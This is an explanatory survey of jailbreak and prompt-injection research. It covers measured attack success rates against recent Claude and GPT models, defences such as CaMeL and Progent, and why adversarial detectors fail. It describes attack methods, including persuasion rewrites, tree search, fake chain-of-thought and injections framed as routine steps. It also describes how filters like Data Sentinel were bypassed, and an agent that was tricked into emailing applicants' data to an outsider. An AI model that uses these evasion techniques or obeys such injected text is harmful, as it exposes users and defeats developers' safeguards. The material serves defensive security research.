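Many current models reason through a request before they answer it, and in principle a model could use that reasoning to notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user. There is little public evidence that this helps. Plushcap summarises a test of GPT-5.2 with Promptfoo, a tool for attacking language models, in which turning on reasoning improved resistance only marginally. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 78.5% of the time and single-turn attacks 61.0%, compared with a baseline of 4.3%. The test took about half an hour, so it is weak evidence of how much reasoning affects resistance,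 or whether it does at all.

Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found an attack class called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which, as the name suggests, passes off the attacker's text as reasoning. According to The Hacker News (2026), these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model from the following year. So developers can mostly fix such a weakness once they know about it, but reasoning at length does not by itself protect a model.

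### Three Claude models under automated attack

The most detailed outside test of recent models is by Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It began in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. The attacker had black-box access and saw only the text that the models returned. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and four kinds of attack:

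- Static disguises (H4RM3L) put the request through a fixed transformation, for example encoding it, splitting it into pieces or presenting it as an encyclopedia article.
- Persuasion (PAP) has another language model rewrite the request once, using a tactic such as an appeal to authority. The attacker gets no feedback.
- Repeated rewriting (PAIR) has the attacking model read each refusal and revise the prompt, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams.
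- Tree search (TAP) grows several variations of each promising prompt and drops the weak ones, to a depth of three.

Five judge models, each from a different company, checked every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Learns from replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
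| Persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The repeated-rewriting figures cover only some of the requests, and not the same ones for both models, so they are rougher than the rest.

Static disguises hardly work any more. The table somewhat overstates the gap between them and tree search, because Franco counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole tree search as one. Even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from a different request, static disguises broke about 1% of requests, still far below 8.5%.

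It is less clear that adapting to the model's replies explains the rest. More than half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, before the attacker had any reply to learn from. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as the full search. The successful attacks all give a new and plausible reason for each request, such as research or staff training, which a fixed template cannot do. Feedback helps them further.

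#### Refusing more often, or resisting better?

Fable 5 looks much more robust than Opus 4.8, but part of the difference comes from how often each model replied at all. Over the tree searches and persuasion attacks together, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76.4% and Fable 5 on only 56.1%. An empty reply can never count as harmful. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a reply:

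| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 loses most of its lead under tree search but keeps it under persuasion, so it seems to be better at handling the requests it answers when attackers use persuasion.

This adjustment also has a weakness, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the crudest prompts, the ones it did answer were harder than average. An empty reply also stops the attack, as the defender wants. Whether that counts as robustness depends on how many harmless requests also get empty replies, and Franco did not test any.

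#### Did the newer model get worse?

The two attacks that all three models faced had a combined success rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest and least robust model. Under tree search, however, Fable 5.1's failure rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Psychological manipulation became its weakest area, with a combined rate of 45.6%. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while both Fable models were at or near zero there.

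Franco acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacking model changed between rounds because a stronger one had become available. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the rates about equally, whereas the rate for persuasion rose about eighteenfold and child-safety failures fell. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a better writer might well help persuasion most. Persuasion rewrites the request once, so it depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for poor writing by trying again. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

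Anthropic's own tests offer some support. According to its system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models when testers sent it a harmful request in a single message. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The result is only weak evidence, because a harmful request is not itself a jailbreak.

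Fable 5 ranks as the most robust model whether one judge is enough or all five must agree. The order of the other two depends on how many judges must agree, and Fable 5.1 ranks worst only if at least three must. The absolute rates also change a lot: for Opus 4.8, the combined rate is 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree.

All these rates probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the attacks were general-purpose methods not adapted to Claude and the judges saw only replies that a faster scorer had already flagged. The rates probably also overstate how often the attacks would succeed against a deployed product, because the test left out the filters, system prompts and monitoring that developers add.

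### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates with many of their models, which lets readers track progress on prompt injection. The fullest breakdown is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

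If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have needed only eight attempts to do as well:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

So the attempts were far from independent. In some test cases an attack must have succeeded quickly, while in others all 200 attempts failed. Developers therefore cannot predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed from the single-attempt success rate, even if they multiply it by the number of attempts.

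Later Claude models did better on the tests for which there are figures from more than one model:

| Test | Attempts | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
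| Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card, and the other figures come from The Decoder. Gray Swan is an outside security firm. The Decoder also reports that Opus 5, running as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, withstood the attacks in all 129 test scenarios.

A zero like this warrants some caution because it applies to one model under one set of attacks. Opus 4.6 also had a failure rate of zero for coding, but a few months later Opus 4.8, a generally more capable model, failed 2.09% of the time on Anthropic's coding test. Opus 4.8 may have been less robust, or the attacks may have improved or the scenarios changed.

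Results for a single model can also conflict. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test, and described its robustness as an agent as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. On coding and computer-use tests, it scored between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian institute Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

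OpenAI relies heavily on GPT-Red, an attacker it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. By August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, web pages or files, succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. Sol is the most capable model in its family, but the cheaper Terra and Luna were slightly more resistant to indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

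In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks is a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if the tests were the same. Indirect attacks are the greater worry in practice because an agent has to read material from strangers to be useful.

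OpenAI's 2.87% and the 2.0% for Opus 5 cannot be used to rank the two companies' models because they measure different things. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's August percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, while Gray Swan's figure is the attacker's success rate after 15 attempts. At 3.77% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The true figure could be far lower because attempts are not independent. The scenarios also differ.

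A very low success rate for GPT-Red's attacks is also mainly evidence that a model resists GPT-Red. If OpenAI trains its models on the attacks that GPT-Red finds, which it has good reason to do, then GPT-Red's success rate will be a poor guide to how well those models resist attackers who search differently, just as one gradient attack was a poor guide to R2D2's weaknesses.

On jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests for cyberattack assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, and supplements the model's own refusals with classifiers and account-level monitoring.

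Those outer layers can hide a change in the model underneath. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's November model in several configurations, using requests for help in evading biological screening. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same configuration. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the change.

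## Can restrictions outside the model limit the damage when it is fooled?

Restrictions outside a language model can stop most of the harmful actions that attackers request through prompt injection, and they have worked well in the few tests against adaptive attackers so far. They do little against false or misleading text, and some prevent agents from finishing much of their legitimate work.

Even resistant models follow some injections, and an attacker can keep trying. Some designers therefore assume that an injection will eventually fool the model, and they limit what the model can do when that happens.

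In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a badly written program pastes them into its own query. After attempts to recognise malicious text failed, developers solved this by fixing the structure of the query before adding the user's text, so that the text can only be data. This remedy does not work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. But each action an agent takes is a tool call, which does have a structure. It consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message, so ordinary software can check it before it runs.

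### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

1. A privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
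2. A quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an injection that fools it cannot make it send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the emails, while the name "Julie" counts as trusted because it came from the user.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who is not authorised to read it.

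A plan can contain branches, such as sending a message only if an email is urgent. Untrusted text can then influence which branch runs, but cannot add a new one.

The policies matter most when the plan takes an argument from untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to "the address in Bob's email", an attacker who can alter that email can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL can stop this only if a policy restricts where a recipient's address may come from.

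### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. The agent still reads untrusted text and may be fooled, but Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules, such as "allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Julie", and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could fool this model too, so Progent checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, and A(P′) is the set that the new rules would allow, there are two cases:

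- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change permits nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically.
- Otherwise, the change permits at least one new call and needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

This lets Progent handle tasks that can't be planned from the request alone. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs approval for more tools. One of those emails contains an injection that asks for the whole inbox. Even if the rule-writing model proposes allowing this, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

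Unlike CaMeL, Progent does not track where an argument came from. If the first rules let the agent email anyone, a change that lets it email only the attacker's address would count as narrowing the rules and take effect without approval.

### One hostile email

Suppose one of the emails in the request about Julie comes from an attacker. The table shows what happens if the rules suit the request and nobody approves an expansion.

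| Attacker's aim | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox to an outside address | Stopped, because the plan has no step that sends email | Stopped, because no rule allows sending email |
| Send the summary to someone other than Julie | Stopped, because the recipient came from the user | Stopped, because the rule allows only Julie |
| Tell Julie that a supplier has new bank details | Not stopped | Not stopped |

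In the last case, the injection puts a false statement in the summary, and the assistant sends it to the right person with a permitted tool. If Julie then pays the supplier's next invoice into the attacker's account, the attacker gets the money without any forbidden tool call. A rule against sending any text derived from outside emails would prevent this, but it would also block every accurate summary of those emails. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text outputs from Progent's scope. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that defending against them is also an explicit non-goal of CaMeL.

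The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information through the program's behaviour instead of its messages. For example, if an error stops the program only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider can learn something about that value by seeing whether a later step ran.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a file, and left places in emails, files and web pages where a tester can insert an injection. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives the number of test cases:

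(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

A later version has 14 attacker goals in the workspace instead of six, which brings the total to 949.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to inspect the environment after the agent acts, for instance to see whether money has moved. It doesn't use a judge model because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that testers can give the agent each attacker goal as a normal request, to confirm that it can do the task. AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack with no harmful side effects, and the ASR. Its built-in attacks are static, but Debenedetti and colleagues meant testers to add adaptive ones.

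Both defences did very well in their designers' own tests. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. Progent cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, although Shi and colleagues had it automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But Shi and colleagues left out two attacker goals that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop them, so the 1.0% does not cover attacks that work through permitted actions.

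*AutoDojo* tested both systems on three of the four environments, leaving out the workspace. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the ASR when the attacker adapted the injections.

| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, Progent | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL | ASR, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
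| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was usually the more secure of the two but reduced task completion far more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points and task completion by 30 points, a tradeoff few developers would accept.

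Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss is much larger than CaMeL's designers reported, probably in part because the designers used a stronger model. The privileged model has to write a program for data it has never seen, which is harder for weaker models.

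### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo makes systems that fix their plan at the start look more capable than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL, one such system, completed none of those six.

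Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Across four models, undefended agents completed 10% to 60% of the tasks, agents with Progent completed 3% to 25%, and agents with CaMeL completed none. CaMeL's ASR was also zero, but that counts for little when the agent completes no tasks. Agents with Progent completed fewer tasks than undefended agents because these tasks involve more tools and more steps, and Progent's rules gradually blocked tools the agent still needed.

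A newer design may avoid much of this loss. ROPE, which shares several authors with AutoDojo, lets the agent plan freely but blocks a sensitive tool call if a key argument came from untrusted content. On the same 60 tasks, a GPT-4o-mini agent's completion rate fell from 46.7% without ROPE to 43.3% with it, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the completion rate fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

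### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if every agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a named recipient, and planted an injection in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

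Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, static attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. These tests used no security policies, so a rule about outside recipients might also have stopped the email. Success rates varied widely between models. The attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so we can't tell from this test whether CaMeL makes that model safer.

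### Do the restrictions hold against adaptive attackers?

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in these systems was based mostly on tests with static attacks, as it had been for the prompting and training defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. They acknowledged that Shi and colleagues had tested Progent against three adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly, but they found no standard, independent test across systems.

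They also point out that these systems usually trust whatever the user types, even though a user may paste in hostile text. Some systems rely on the user to approve risky actions, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them. Tracking where data came from can also miss side channels.

Their protocol gives the attacker full knowledge of the rules and calls for four types of attack:

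- optimising the wording of injections against the deployed system
- making untrusted data look as if it came from a trusted source
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- probing for side channels

Testers also record how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much the defence slows it down.

The first run covered only a small part of this protocol. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the test three times. Their adaptive injection presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that Progent's rule-writing model would permit it.

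| Measure | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one overall, which suggests that it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, but they did not test this by running the same attack without Progent. The rise in banking is only one or two of 72 cases per run. The result is therefore weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. There is good evidence that Progent has drawbacks with a small model, since it also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

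AutoDojo is a stronger test because it revises each injection over six rounds, using feedback on which versions succeeded. Its few successes against CaMeL all came in the travel environment. That environment includes the hotel-steering goals that Shi and colleagues left out, so some of the successful attacks may have used only permitted actions. But AutoDojo's attacker does not know which defence is in place, so the test does not meet the standard of the June protocol.

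*Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026) tested a system called CoDA against an attacker who knew the defence. CoDA fixes the rules before the attack and enforces them while the model generates its output, so the model cannot produce a forbidden action. With ideal rules, no attack succeeded in any of the four environments. When a language model selected the rules instead, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking cases, even though the enforcement was the same.

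## Can adversarial inputs be detected when the attacker knows the detector?

Adversarial inputs usually can't be detected when the attacker knows the detector. Attacks designed around a particular detector have evaded nearly all the detectors researchers tested this way, for images since 2017 and for language models since 2025. Anthropic's classifiers for questions about weapons of mass destruction have held up best. In a test published in January 2026, attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, though they had found more in earlier versions.

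Detectors look for attacks in four main ways:

- Input statistics: An altered image may have unusual fine detail, and a suffix written by an optimiser may be gibberish that a language model finds very improbable. The detector computes a number from the input and flags extreme values.
- Internal activations: These are the numbers that a model's layers compute while processing an input. The simplest such detector, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.
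- A second model: The developer trains a separate classifier on examples of attacks and of harmless inputs.
- A hidden test signal: The defender gives a model a secret task and checks whether the input stops the model from doing it.

All four depend on attacks differing from harmless inputs in some way that the attacker cannot remove.

### Ten image detectors

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven recent papers and evaded all ten. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes three attackers. The first does not know that there is a detector, the second knows everything, including the detector's weights, and the third knows how the defender trained the detector but has no copy of it.

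Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

When Carlini and Wagner tailored their attack to each of ten detectors, five added no robustness. Three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, people still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

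Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test images. One used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered from most to least important in the training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the least important patterns contributed far more to attacked images than to ordinary ones, because the attacks had left faint grey marks on the black border around each digit. An attacker can remove this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

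Another detector flagged images whose inner-layer activations were unlike those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical by this measure than the originals.

### One objective for classifier and detector

Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together by treating them as a single classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". Let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the picture. The extra label's score is:

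adversarial score = (D + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary label)

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a cat "dog". After some steps, "dog" scores 6, "cat" scores 4, and D is 0.5. The extra label has the highest score, (1 + 0.5) × 6 = 9, so the attack has not succeeded yet. A few steps later, "dog" still scores 6, but D has fallen to −0.25. The extra label now scores (1 − 0.25) × 6 = 4.5, so "dog" has the highest score and the attack succeeds. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, "dog" can have the highest score overall only when the classifier mislabels the cat and the detector does not flag the image. The attacker can therefore run an existing attack on the combined classifier without modifying the attack.

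The formula also keeps the extra label's score in roughly the same range as the others. If that score varied by several orders of magnitude, it would be hard to balance fooling the model against keeping the change small when using gradient descent.

Carlini and Wagner used the formula against a separate network that had caught 98% of attacks on MNIST digits when the attacker ignored it. The new attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The attacker also did not need the weights. Against a closely related detector, they trained their own copy on different images and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the real system 98% of the time, as often as the same method fooled an undefended classifier.

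### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers had turned to detection because it looked easier than classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half that size, if computing time does not matter.

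The theorem counts a detector as robust on a picture if it meets two conditions. It must accept the clean picture and label it correctly, and for every change up to a distance ε, it must either reject the changed picture or still label it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
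2. If it rejects the input, search every picture within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted picture.

Suppose a detector is robust up to 8/255 and an attacker changes a cat picture by 4/255. If the detector rejects the changed picture, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of it for a picture the detector accepts. The search must find one, because the original cat picture is in that range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any picture it accepts there must be labeled "cat".

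Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips cannot turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the received bits.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to some picture within ε/2 of it. It also rejects some clean pictures, so its clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy.

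Nobody can run these searches exactly on a large neural network, so the theorem does not give developers a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. An extraordinary result in detection would imply a nearly as extraordinary result in classification, because the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Evidence at the time suggested that robust classifiers were limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

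Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted them all from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had 5% classification errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms, so its designers were claiming a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of scored 10% at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known on at least one dataset. The table shows five of the claims, including one that passed the check:

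| Images | Limit for the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

In one case no comparison was necessary, because the designers claimed robustness on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace the picture with one of a different digit.

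The check cannot prove that a detector fails, since its designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. But most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. A detector that passes the check may also be weak.

The theorem still allows for useful detectors. A detector could cover up to twice the distance that a classifier can, and it may reach that limit without an impractically slow search. One certified detector has a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the 39% proven for the best certified classifier of the time at 4/255. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a patch's size does not. The theorem is of little use for jailbreaks too, since they usually have no original prompt to measure from.

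### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that the attacks in the standard test for image classifiers would rarely work in practice, because a simple detector catches them. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which splits an image, or the activations it produces, into coarse and fine patterns. A small classifier then checks whether the strengths of those patterns are unusual.

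Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and counted the images that both fooled it and escaped detection. Depending on the version of the detector, 0% to 7% of AutoAttack's images did so, compared with 41% to 55% for two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The older attacks search for the smallest change that works, whereas AutoAttack is allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues found that lowering this limit did not remove the problem of detectability, and that AutoAttack's images became easier to detect at higher resolutions.

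A robust accuracy score does not predict how a classifier would do with a detector in front of it, so the objection is correct on that point. But nobody had optimised any of these images to avoid detection. AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so it does nothing to keep an image's Fourier spectrum close to that of a clean image. The detector had also trained on images from each attack it was tested on, yet it did little better than chance on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images. Judging by its reported scores, the version that detected all of AutoAttack's images also flagged about 8% of clean ones.

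A detector that scores perfectly against a fixed attack can fail against an adaptive one, as Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) show in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They trained detectors of six designs on images from ordinary PGD and measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. All six scored 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Lapid and colleagues then used an attack that targets both the classifier and the detector, and adjusts each step so that progress against one does not undo progress against the other. The average AUC fell to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, which means the detectors usually gave attacked images lower suspicion scores than clean ones. The six designs did not include the Fourier detectors of Lorenz and colleagues.

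Lapid and colleagues then used adversarial training on the detectors, recomputing the joint attack throughout training. The average AUC under that attack rose to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on SVHN. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, at most about 2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on average.

Tramèr's check gives reason for caution about this result. The classifiers mislabelled about 7% of clean images, so robust accuracy with detection would be at least 100% − 7% − 5% − 2% = 86%. That implies a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the RobustBench record is 73.71%. The attack was more likely too weak. Lapid and colleagues report that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps. They interpret this as robustness, but gradient masking can produce the same pattern.

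### Filters for language models

Developers often put a detector in front of a language model or behind it, because they can add one without retraining the model. Six of the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues were detectors of this kind:

| Detector | Method | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Second model | ASR above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Second model | ASR above 90% |
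| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | ASR above 90% |
| PIGuard | Second model | ASR 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden second run | ASR 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

The filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack each filter's verdict and confidence score. People also beat the filters without an automated search, producing 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

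Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine administrative step, in the same words a legitimate document might use. A filter that checks such a passage out of context can catch it only by also flagging many legitimate documents.

Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Its developers trained it to be easily distracted by injections, so that it would fail when one was present. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find text that let the detector repeat the key but still changed what the main model did. In one case, the user had asked for the sentiment of a message and the attacker wanted a spam label. The attack redefined the task so that sentiment became a clue to whether the message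 was spam. Under attacks found this way, the main model did the attacker's tasks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

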